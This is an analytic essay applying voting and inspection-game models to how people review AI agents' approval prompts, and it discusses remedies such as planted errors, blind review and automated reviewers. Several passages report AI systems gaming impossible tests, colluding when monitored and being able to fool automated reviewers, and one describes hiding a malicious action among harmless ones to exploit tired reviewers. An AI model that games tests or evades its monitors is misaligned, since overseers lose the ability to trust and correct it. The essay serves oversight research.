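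Suppose each participant approves or refuses 100 commands while doing other work. The prompt shows a short summary, and participants have to click to see the command itself, so the researchers can record who looked. Each command has the same chance of being faulty, either 2% or 10%, and the researchers tell participants the true figure. The commands are independent, so 50 harmless ones in a row don't change the odds for the next. Participants lose either $5 or $20 for every faulty command they approve. Some believe that an AI agent wrote the commands, and others that a colleague did. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

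| Comparison | Cost-benefit choice | Habituation | Automation bias | Low-prevalence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late prompts and early ones | No difference | Fewer people look late | No difference | No difference |
| $20 loss and $5 loss | More look at $20 | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Colleague and AI agent | No difference | No difference | More look at the colleague's | No difference |
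| 10% faulty and 2% faulty | More look at 10% | No difference | No difference | People who look miss fewer at 10% |

If reading a command takes 20 seconds and a participant's time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs about 17 cents. With a 2% error rate and a 60% chance of spotting a fault, checking is worth that cost only if the loss from a fault would be more than about $14. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that participants will skip the check when the potential loss is $5 and read the command when it is $20. At a 10% error rate, the threshold falls to about $2.80, so they should read the command in both cases.

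If people check actions less often as the session goes on, even though they know the error rate, the cause is either habituation or tiredness. To find out which, the researchers could give some participants a rest halfway through, which should help if they are tired, and change the prompt's appearance for others, which should help if they have become habituated.

In ordinary work nobody tells reviewers the error rate, so another group should have to learn it from experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations learned from experience affect people's searches differently from expectations set by instructions. If this group checks less and less while the informed group does not, the decline comes from learning the rate.

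Someone can click to open a command without reading it properly, so some inattentive people would count as having looked. No laboratory bonus matters as much as losing a week's work, either. A field test could plant a single dangerous-looking prompt, as Anthropic did, in the sessions of volunteers working on their own projects, who would be randomly assigned to see it early or late. About 105 volunteers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%.

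## Where does human review differ from voting?

Political economists built their voting models for people who cast a secret ballot every few years and can abstain. Reviewers of AI actions may answer prompts all day, under their own names, and often can't decline. Some of these differences only change the numbers in these models, but others reverse their predictions.

### A skipped check looks like an approval

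Unlike an abstention, a skipped check usually produces an approval, and colleagues may take that approval as evidence that somebody has read the command.

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models a similar problem in academic peer review. A scientist invited to review a paper can decline, work (read the paper and write a report) or shirk (submit a report that an AI wrote). In the baseline example, accepting the invitation costs 0.08 in time and trouble, and a report that looks careful earns 0.25 in credit. An AI-written report earns a share γ of that credit, depending on how closely it resembles a careful one. The payoffs are therefore:

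- 0 for declining
- 0.25γ − 0.08 for shirking
- 0.17 minus the effort of reading for working, where reading takes more conscientious people less effort

When γ is below 0.32, shirking is less rewarding than declining, so one scientist in eight accepts and reads the paper, and the other seven decline. The journal has to send about 16 invitations to get two reports, both of them careful. When γ reaches 0.32, the other seven also accept, but they don't read the paper. The journal then needs only two invitations to get two reports, with a 77% chance that neither reviewer has read the paper. As γ rises further, some of the conscientious reviewers stop reading too.

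Hakobyan expects the mechanism to operate wherever poorly paid people make judgments, as in grant review and content moderation. Approval prompts may be an extreme case, because approving without reading looks exactly like approving after a careful check. γ is therefore 1, and nobody in the model would make the effort to read.

Openly declining to review an action is safer than approving it unread, because others then know it still needs a reader. Suppose a prompt goes to three colleagues in turn. Each has a 25% chance of reading it, and a reader catches a fault 60% of the time. If those who don't read the prompt pass it on, 58% of faulty actions find a reader, and 23% go ahead because that reader misses the fault. The other 42% wait, and everyone can see that nobody has read them. If those who don't read click "approve" instead, the first colleague's answer is final and 85% of faulty actions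 go ahead. However, passing prompts on also leaves 42% of sound actions waiting.

A voting theorist could reply that a skipped check is an uninformed vote under compulsory voting. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues that forcing uninterested people to vote adds random votes and can elect the less popular candidate. In an experiment reported in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014), compulsion led some people to vote against their own information, as theory predicts. When people could abstain, those who voted tended to follow their information.

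Comparing human review to voting works well, except that random votes fall on both sides, whereas skipped checks nearly all count as approval. A thousand people voting at random typically shift the margin by around 30 votes, while a thousand unread approvals shift it by 1,000.

### One flag can stop an action

One vote matters less as the electorate grows. But when a single reviewer's flag is enough to stop an action, the value of a check depends more on what the other reviewers do than on how many there are.

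Suppose 11 people review a faulty action, and anyone who checks it has a 60% chance of finding the fault. The table shows the chance that one person's check changes the outcome when one flag is enough and when a majority of six is needed.

| How often each of the ten colleagues checks | One flag is enough | Six flags needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 in 16,000 | 12% |
| Half the time | 1.7% | 6% |
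| One time in ten | 32% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Never | 60% | 0 |

Under majority rule, checking is pointless for a reviewer who suspects that everyone else is skipping, because one flag cannot outweigh ten unread approvals. Carelessness can therefore spread through the team. If one flag is enough to stop an action, the same suspicion gives the reviewer more reason to check, because a check is most useful when nobody else makes one.

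Voting theorists have already studied this rule, since a jury that must be unanimous to convict also gives each member a veto. The same reasoning applies, although p is calculated differently. But the intuition from national elections that one person hardly ever matters does not apply here.

### Reviewers have to work for their information

In the basic voting models, what people know is fixed before they vote, and the effort of voting is mainly the trip to the polls. Reviewers answer nearly every approval prompt, and the effort lies in understanding the command. Researchers therefore cannot test these models on human review by counting who takes part, because an approval log records only that people answered.

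The swing voter's curse gives an uninformed reviewer less reason to skip a check when they can become informed by reading the command. A reviewer who finds a fault may also be able to prove it, for example by showing colleagues the line that deletes the wrong folder. That reviewer can then persuade the rest, while a voter with a private hint about the better candidate may not be able to.

However, many voting models include the effort of becoming informed. In Großer and Seebauer's laboratory committees, for example, larger groups bought more hints on average than smaller ones. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* found in an experiment that compulsory voting led people to gather more information when it was cheap, again as theory predicts. The effort that checking takes therefore rules out only the simplest voting models as explanations of human review.

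Mechtenberg and Tyran (2016) studied groups that could either vote or leave the decision to an expert. People were more motivated to gather information when they had asked to vote than when the researchers imposed voting on them. Few programmers ask for approval prompts, so they may be less motivated to check the actions they are asked to approve.

### Reviewers work under their own names

When the ballot is secret, nobody can reward or punish a person for a particular vote, so the vote can affect the voter only through the result or through conscience. An employer, by contrast, can assign a prompt to a reviewer, pay for the work, record the answer and blame the reviewer later.

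Holding reviewers individually responsible for what they approve can remove the temptation to rely on colleagues. Suppose a company fines a programmer $200 for every faulty action they approve, even if a colleague stops it. The chance that nobody else would have caught the error, s, then no longer affects the programmer's decision. With a 1% error rate and a 60% detection rate, a check saves the programmer $1.20 in expected fines, whether they have two colleagues or 20.

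The effect of blame on reviewers depends on what the company records. If it logs only clicks, reviewers who read the commands get the same credit as those who don't, as in Hakobyan's model. Blame can also make reviewers too cautious. Someone who is blamed for missed errors but not for delays has a reason to refuse any unfamiliar command without trying hard to understand it.

The calculus of voting can account for all this by counting fines and reputation, along with duty, as part of the benefit of checking. Theorists also study votes that others can see. *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited* examines how transparency affects committees. The objection that the duty term is circular is also weaker for reviewers, because a researcher can read their pay and penalties in a contract instead of inferring them from behaviour. In this respect, the model may be easier to test on reviewers than on voters.

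### Reviewers decide hundreds of times

In the original example without a backup, a programmer's check stops an error about once in 167 commands. A programmer who checks 1,000 commands has a 99.8% chance of stopping at least one error. Someone who votes in 20 evenly split elections, each with 5 million voters, has only about a 0.4% chance of ever deciding one. A reviewer can therefore be wrong to conclude that checking doesn't matter, even though the next check probably won't stop an error.

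Repetition also changes q and c. A reviewer's estimate of the error rate changes with experience, and reading the fortieth command of the afternoon may take more effort than reading the first. A model of a single decision leaves out both changes.

Voters get tired too, though. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) compares votes on the same contest when it appears higher or lower on the ballot, depending on how many local issues come before it. The more decisions people had already faced, the more often they abstained or took a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. The paper estimates that without this fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in the data would have passed instead of failing.

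Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and they may have tired as voters do. But tired voters tend to reject proposed laws and leave things as they are, while tired reviewers tend to approve an AI agent's actions because that is the easiest way to get back to work.

### What if the AI responds to being checked?

An AI agent's error rate may depend on how often reviewers check it, because the agent, or the company that trains it, might behave differently if checks are rare. In the example of the Illinois-style ballot question, how people voted did not affect whether the alternative was expensive or cheap to carry out.

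Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which they first developed in the 1960s to plan the monitoring of arms treaties. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a simple version. One player decides whether to break a rule, the other decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the payoff to the person under inspection first and the inspector's payoff second.

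| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the other player should violate. The inspector should then inspect, the other player should comply, and inspecting becomes a waste of effort. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with each player's probabilities making the other indifferent:

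- If the chance of a violation is v, inspecting pays v − (1 − v) on average and not inspecting pays −2v. These are equal when v is 1/4.
- If the chance of an inspection is i, violating pays −i + 2(1 − i) on average and complying pays 0. These are equal when i is 2/3.

If a harsher penalty makes an inspected violator lose 4 instead of 1, the inspection rate falls from two-thirds to one-third, but the violation rate stays at one-quarter. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime. If the inspector collects the fine, however, a larger fine gives the inspector more reason to look, so violations fall along with inspections.

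The inspection game also changes how we should expect a reviewer to respond when checking gets easier. The programmer with a $1 check, a 60% detection rate and a $200 loss stops checking if fewer than one command in 120 is faulty. An AI that makes honest mistakes could have an error rate above or below that threshold. An AI that benefited from misbehaving, and knew these figures, would in equilibrium misbehave in exactly one command in 120. Suppose a better display then halves the effort of a check. If the error rate is fixed, the programmer has more reason to check. In the inspection game, misbehaviour falls to one command in 240 and the programmer checks no more often than before, so an approval log would not show that the display had helped.

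*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI "solver" that writes code and an AI "auditor" that can challenge it. The paper assumes only that training makes rewarded behaviour more common, not that either model thinks about rewards. Stronger penalties make the solver more reliable, which leaves the auditor with fewer errors to catch and less reason to audit. The two models generally do not settle into the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards of both during training. In tests with a small coding system, this reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52%.

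An inspector can prevent more violations by making a binding promise to inspect at a set rate. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls this leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that in a game played over several periods, if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium inspection rate, the other player complies as long as inspections remain. In the table, a promise to inspect slightly more than two-thirds of the time would be enough to secure compliance. But this inspector would not want to make that promise, because its payoff is 1 when it catches a violation and at most 0 when the other player complies. A company that cares about preventing harm would have different payoffs from a reviewer who earns credit for catching errors.

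### Do AI systems behave as the inspection game predicts?

AI systems do react to being told about checks, but not always as if they were weighing the chance of getting caught. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, so that any pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Different sentences added to its instructions had these effects:

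| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The most effective sentence did not mention an observer. In a later run, Ghosh gave the model a private tool and falsely told it that nobody would record or review its use. An agent trying to avoid detection should have used that tool to cheat. The model cheated on four tasks, but never through the tool. The sentences about review may have worked mainly by reminding the model of what was expected, although the experiment cannot distinguish this from an attempt to avoid detection.

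Announcing a check has worked less well elsewhere. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents cheated only slightly less after being told that a human auditor reviewed their chat. They also posted twice as many messages about their own tasks, many of which pointed out a contradictory test. The agents seem to have treated the auditor as somebody to report problems to. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only marginally, and in one condition an agent colluded more when told its thoughts were monitored.

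The people who produce the work may respond to weak review even if the AI does not. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who choose between pleasing reviewers and exploring riskier ideas, and reviewers who choose between assessing papers carefully and superficially. Superficial review rewards papers written to please reviewers. If those papers are quick to produce, they add to the reviewers' workload, which makes superficial review more attractive.

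Suppose researchers prefer to write papers that aim to please once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers prefer to be superficial once more than 50% of papers aim to please. A field that starts with both shares at 30% moves towards careful review, while one that starts with both at 60% moves towards superficial review. In the inspection game, neglect corrects itself because violations make inspection worthwhile again. In this example, widespread superficial review encourages more papers that aim to please, which in turn encourage more superficial review. A software company could be in a similar position if its agents produce more code than people can read and it judges those agents by how often people approve their work.

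In defense of the voting model, candidates also adapt to voters, so elections are less passive than the simplest models suggest. Many of an agent's errors are also probably unintentional and do not depend on who is reviewing its actions. A fixed error rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for one afternoon's prompts, but it is harder to defend over several years if developers use reviewers' approvals to train the next agent.

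### What if the agent decides when to ask?

In the inspection game, the two sides want different things. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human whose interests are close enough for them to cooperate. At each step, the agent either acts by itself ("play") or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts the agent or oversees it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
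|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

Oversight works only if the agent asks and the human checks. If a reviewer approves without reading, the result is the same as if the agent had never asked. In Overman and Bayati's model, the human also cannot stop an agent that chooses to act without asking. They made this assumption to represent situations where forcing the agent to stop would be impractical or impossible.

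Overman and Bayati's main result is that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human does not lose from the change. First, the game must be a "Markov potential game", which has a shared score such that whenever one player alone changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. Second, apart from the shared score, the human must not benefit from being asked more often, which they call the ask-burden assumption.

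Suppose the agent stops asking at one step and gains 3. By the first condition, the shared score also rises by 3. The human's payoff is the shared score plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour. By the second condition, that part does not fall when the agent asks less, so the human gains at least 3.

Either condition can fail in ordinary work. A reviewer paid per prompt benefits from being asked, which may violate the second condition. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly might gain by deleting a folder without asking, while the user loses the files, and no shared score would then guarantee that both gain.

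A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same payoff, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of playing exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce that oversight without making the result unsafe. But with identical payoffs, the main result is almost true by definition, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other, so the difficult part is making the payoffs identical.

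Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, the agent's switch from asking to acting can lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a difference of only 0.1 allows a loss of up to 40. In their grid world test, the penalty for stepping into lava is 50, so the guarantee can become weak even when interests nearly match.

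A more realistic test used two language models, one playing the agent and the other the human, trained on scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, those rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when they receive the same reward, but since no person took part, it does not show that a person would stay attentive.

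The voting model still helps explain the human's side of this game, because an agent that asks selectively changes the value of a check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are faulty, and the agent asks about only 50 commands, eight of them faulty. The error rate among the prompts is then 16% instead of 1%, and the programmer's $1 check is worth $19.20 instead of $1.20. Reading all 50 costs $50 and catches about five faults, while reading all 1,000 would cost $1,000 and catch six. But the programmer can't stop the two faulty commands that the agent didn't ask about.

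## What makes reviewers check more?

A reviewer checks an action if q × d × s × h × L + D is greater than the effort c, so any remedy for skipped checks has to raise a term on the left or reduce c. For example, Hossain and colleagues found that fuller displays made people better at spotting unsafe actions (a higher d), but adding the full log more than doubled the time per decision. The table shows which terms some other remedies change.

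| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send people fewer, riskier actions | Raises q and lowers c | Some faulty actions never reach a person |
| Plant errors | Raises the apparent q | People spend time on false prompts |
| Name the reviewer and give feedback | Raises L and D | Reviewers may become too cautious |
| Keep reviewers' findings apart | Raises s | People repeat one another's work |
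| Require two people | Adds a check but lowers s | Each check is worth less to the person making it |
| Leave routine approvals to an automated reviewer | Removes most prompts | Nobody sees what the automated reviewer misses |

### Fewer and riskier prompts

If each review tires the reviewer, sending every action to a person can let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. Turan simulates this with 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules and an AI model score each action's risk, and the software sends actions that score above a threshold to a person.

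The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer misses a dangerous action 10% of the time at the 30th review, half the time at the 50th and 80% of the time from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
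|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is perfect at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The formula also has no term for rest. Five fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, could share the 125 actions and miss nothing, so a company could rotate its reviewers instead of sending them fewer actions.

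An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, if the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack always fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Reviewers can also be overloaded without an attacker. One danger Reid and colleagues list for systems with many agents is that oversight reaches its limit before people can step in.

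Most of the actions in Turan's paper are dangerous, but few are in ordinary work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are faulty and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 would catch about two of the faulty ones, because nearly all the reviews happen after the reviewer's reliability has fallen to its minimum. If the software sends only 50 commands, eight of them faulty, the reviewer catches seven. But if only two of those 50 are faulty, the reviewer catches fewer than by reviewing all 1,000. The software therefore has to pick out at least three of the ten faulty commands for the remedy to help.

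Turan's risk scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well. The software had to send the reviewer nearly every safe action to avoid letting any dangerous one through unseen. People may also disagree about which actions to send. When Turan gave an AI model three personalities to stand in for human reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Fewer prompts may not lead to closer reading either, since they didn't in Yan's experiment.

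### Planted errors

Airport security software regularly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they caught them. A company could test reviewers in the same way by planting faulty-looking commands among an AI agent's approval prompts.

Planted errors can make checking worthwhile for the programmer whose check costs $1 but is worth only 60 cents because a backup catches half of all errors. Suppose the company plants errors in 2% of prompts and cuts the programmer's bonus by $50 for each one they miss. If a check catches 60% of errors, this adds 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 = 60 cents to its value. The check is now worth $1.20, so the programmer starts checking. The extra 60 cents doesn't depend on backups or colleagues, because nobody else can catch a planted error for the programmer.

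If missing a planted error has no consequences, a reviewer who knows about the scheme and weighs the odds has no new reason to check. More frequent errors might still help people who miss faults only because faults are rare, but they might also make people flag more sound actions.

Planted errors also make it possible to estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, which cannot be done with an approval log alone. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%. If they also catch six real errors, there were probably about ten real errors in total, of which they missed four. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate is also rough, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way would take over 90 planted errors, or about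 4,600 prompts if 2% of them contain a planted error.

AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, describes a "forced error" mode for high-risk systems. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes the wrong dose, and the doctor has to notice and enter the right one. The provider would build this mode, and the organisation using the system would run it for training and for testing its staff before release. The guide limits it to test environments, because a mistake planted during real use could lead to an actual error. But people who know they are in a test may be more alert than they are at work. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way around this problem for approval prompts, because its dangerous commands appeared only on the screen.

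AESIA recommends the mode as a way to comply with the AI Act's provision on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provision addresses only providers, although the bias also arises from people's motivation and how their organisation works, and a provider controls neither. An employer that gives its staff ten seconds per prompt could undo whatever they learned from the forced errors.

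### Making the loss personal

In Cymek's control-room experiments, people with a partner missed more failures than people working alone, but not when they expected feedback on their own performance. At Meta, naming a reviewer shortened delays. Both measures give a reviewer something to gain or lose from their own check. Feedback is hard to give because someone has to find the missed errors first. A company can solve this by planting errors, since it knows where they are.

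People may also check more if they feel responsible for the outcome, a feeling that belongs under D in the inequality. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling changes when software narrows a person's options. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example in bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. In the last, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated their own responsibility.

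People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. People with one action also chose correctly more often and faster, but those with two did no better than those with six. In this experiment, software could therefore remove most of the bad options without making people feel less responsible, but this didn't improve their decisions until only one action was left.

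An approval prompt resembles the version with one action, because the reviewer can accept or reject what the AI proposes. The comparison isn't exact, because refusing a command stops it, whereas rejecting everything could not save the drone. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Still, a prompt might make a programmer feel more responsible if it offered a real alternative, such as moving a folder to the recycle bin instead of deleting it.

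Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt after a simulated crash, not how carefully they checked, so their results don't show that a reviewer who feels more responsible will read more commands. They also warn that an overseer who is held responsible without having a real choice can become a scapegoat. Such an overseer has good reason to worry about blame but no way to prevent the harm.

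### Keeping checks independent

A second check is most useful when it finds what the first one missed. Blind review is the simplest way to encourage this. The software could hide each reviewer's answer until everyone has responded, so that nobody mistakes an approval that a colleague clicked without reading for a check. In Cymek's experiments, hiding a partner's findings prevented loafing among busy people checking chemicals, but made little difference to pairs' results in the letter search. Under blind review, the second reviewer may also spend time on a problem the first has already found. Reviewers still know that they have a colleague, so each can hope that the other will do the work.

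Reviewers can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI, though doing so may speed up their work. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), an article on academic peer review, argues that when several reviewers privately rely on similar AI models, they tend to make the same mistakes. UC Davis' summary of the research, also titled *Fighting Fire with Fire*, warns that the same can happen when a journal gives all its reviewers one AI assessment and they rely on it too much.

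*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models whether a journal with two reviewers should give an AI assessment to both, one or neither. Giving it to only one can be best. If both see it, they may investigate related questions and share blind spots. If only one sees it, the journal benefits from the AI through that reviewer and still gets an independent opinion from the other.

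For example, suppose a large code change by an agent contains 100 faults, and an AI assessment points out 40 of them. A reviewer without the assessment finds 40% of all faults. A reviewer with it finds the 40 it points out and half of the other 60.

| Who sees the assessment | Faults found by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 64 |
| One reviewer | 82 |
| Both, and it leads them to the same further faults | 70 |
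| Both, and they find further faults independently | 85 |

So the best choice depends on whether the assessment leads reviewers to check the same places. Gans points out that a journal can test this without knowing any paper's true quality, by randomly varying who gets the assessment and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. A software company could do the same with code reviews. Withholding the assessment from one reviewer works only if that person doesn't get a similar one elsewhere. If reviewers already use their own AI tools, an official assessment may help by replacing some of that private use, and Gans finds that giving it to only one reviewer may still be best.

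In Gans's model, a journal can also withhold the AI's report until reviewers have submitted their reviews and still influence what they check, as long as they know in advance which issues the report will cover. For example, a reviewer who knows that the AI will test whether the code runs can spend that time considering whether it should be run.

### Do two signatures mean two checks?

The EU's AI Act includes a two-person rule. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14* in the European Commission's current text, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people by comparing their face, voice or other features with a database, typically without their active involvement. *Recital 17* excludes systems that only confirm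 that a person is who they claim to be, for example to unlock a device.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It could therefore disappear where a wrong match can do the most harm, such as by leading to an arrest, and remain for milder uses, such as software that searches media archives for public figures, one of the examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance.

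No organisation has to follow the rule yet, so there is no record of how people behave under it. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Either person can block a wrong match by refusing to confirm it, so each is tempted to leave the checking to the other, as in any review where one flag is enough. Suppose a person who checks a wrong match has a 90% chance of noticing the error. If both people check every match, 1% of wrong matches get through. If only one of them checks, 10% do, and if each checks half the time, 30% do. The log shows two confirmations for every wrong match that gets through, whether both people, one or neither checked it.

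The word "separately" suggests that the drafters wanted two real checks, but the act's explanatory text does little to secure them. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. One of the verifiers may be the person operating the system. The recital doesn't say that the first person's answer should be hidden from the second. Westbrook's team found that the Australian nurses they observed completed most of their required double-checks, but hardly any were independent.

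*Article 12* in the European Commission's text requires these systems to log who verified each result, so an employer or a court can trace a wrong match to two named people. An organisation could also look for pairs of confirmations only seconds apart, or plant wrong matches and count how many each person rejects. Planted matches would give better evidence, because a reviewer can wait a minute and then confirm a match without looking at it.

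In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study a more general version of the two-person rule. They want to divide a series of decisions among agents so that at least k of them are responsible for any harm. As in Jiang and Naumov's work, an agent is responsible if at some point it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

In their example, six factories around three lakes dump their waste one after another, and each can use either of two lakes. Four factories border each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. If one agent controls all six factories, only that agent can be responsible. Now suppose one agent controls the first three and another the last three. Either agent can send one factory's waste to each lake. The other agent can then send waste from at most two factories to any one lake, for a total of three, which is too little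 to kill the fish. Fish can therefore die only if neither agent spreads its waste this way, so both are responsible.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if decisions can be divided so that at least k agents are responsible for every harm, they can also be divided among exactly k agents with the same result. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division. A company that wants two people to answer for every harmful action therefore never needs more than two, although more people might catch more errors.

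The biometric rule meets this standard with k equal to 2, because either person can withhold confirmation. But two people can be responsible in this sense for a wrong match that neither looked at. The model also assumes that decision-makers know which decisions came before theirs, so it doesn't help reviewers who see only one part of an AI agent's work. And, as in the volunteer's dilemma, requiring a second person reduces each person's incentive to check.

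### Letting people abstain openly

A company can also stop asking people for approvals that they are unlikely to consider. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can do little damage. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet, Auto-review sends the request to a second AI agent instead of the user. The second agent approves or refuses the request based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

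In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review refused seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so only three reached the user. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than before. In tests with dangerous actions, most of them artificial, Auto-review caught at least nine in ten.

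Users who turn on Auto-review are abstaining, as a voter might, and leaving the decision to the automated reviewer. The swing voter's curse suggests this is sensible if the reviewer has better information than they do. Anthropic's comparison gives some reason to think it does, because a classifier blocked far more planted commands than the testers did.

OpenAI's evidence that Auto-review suits its users is weaker than it looks. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved about 99% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, this agreement shows only that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users would approve.

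Auto-review also makes different mistakes from a tired person. Testers found ways to trick it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be relied on to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and automatically stops the session after repeated refusals.

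The few requests that still reach people should be worth reading, because the automated reviewer has already objected and the agent has found no alternative. A user may know something that neither AI does, for example that a folder contains only temporary files. Users who see so few prompts also have little chance to form a habit of approving them.

People also decide where the sandbox ends and which commands can run outside it without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file always let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. A decision like this is far more likely to matter than a single approval. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, reading a single command has at most a 0.1% chance of preventing harm. A rule that lets 1,000 commands run unreviewed has a 63%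 chance of allowing at least one harmful one.
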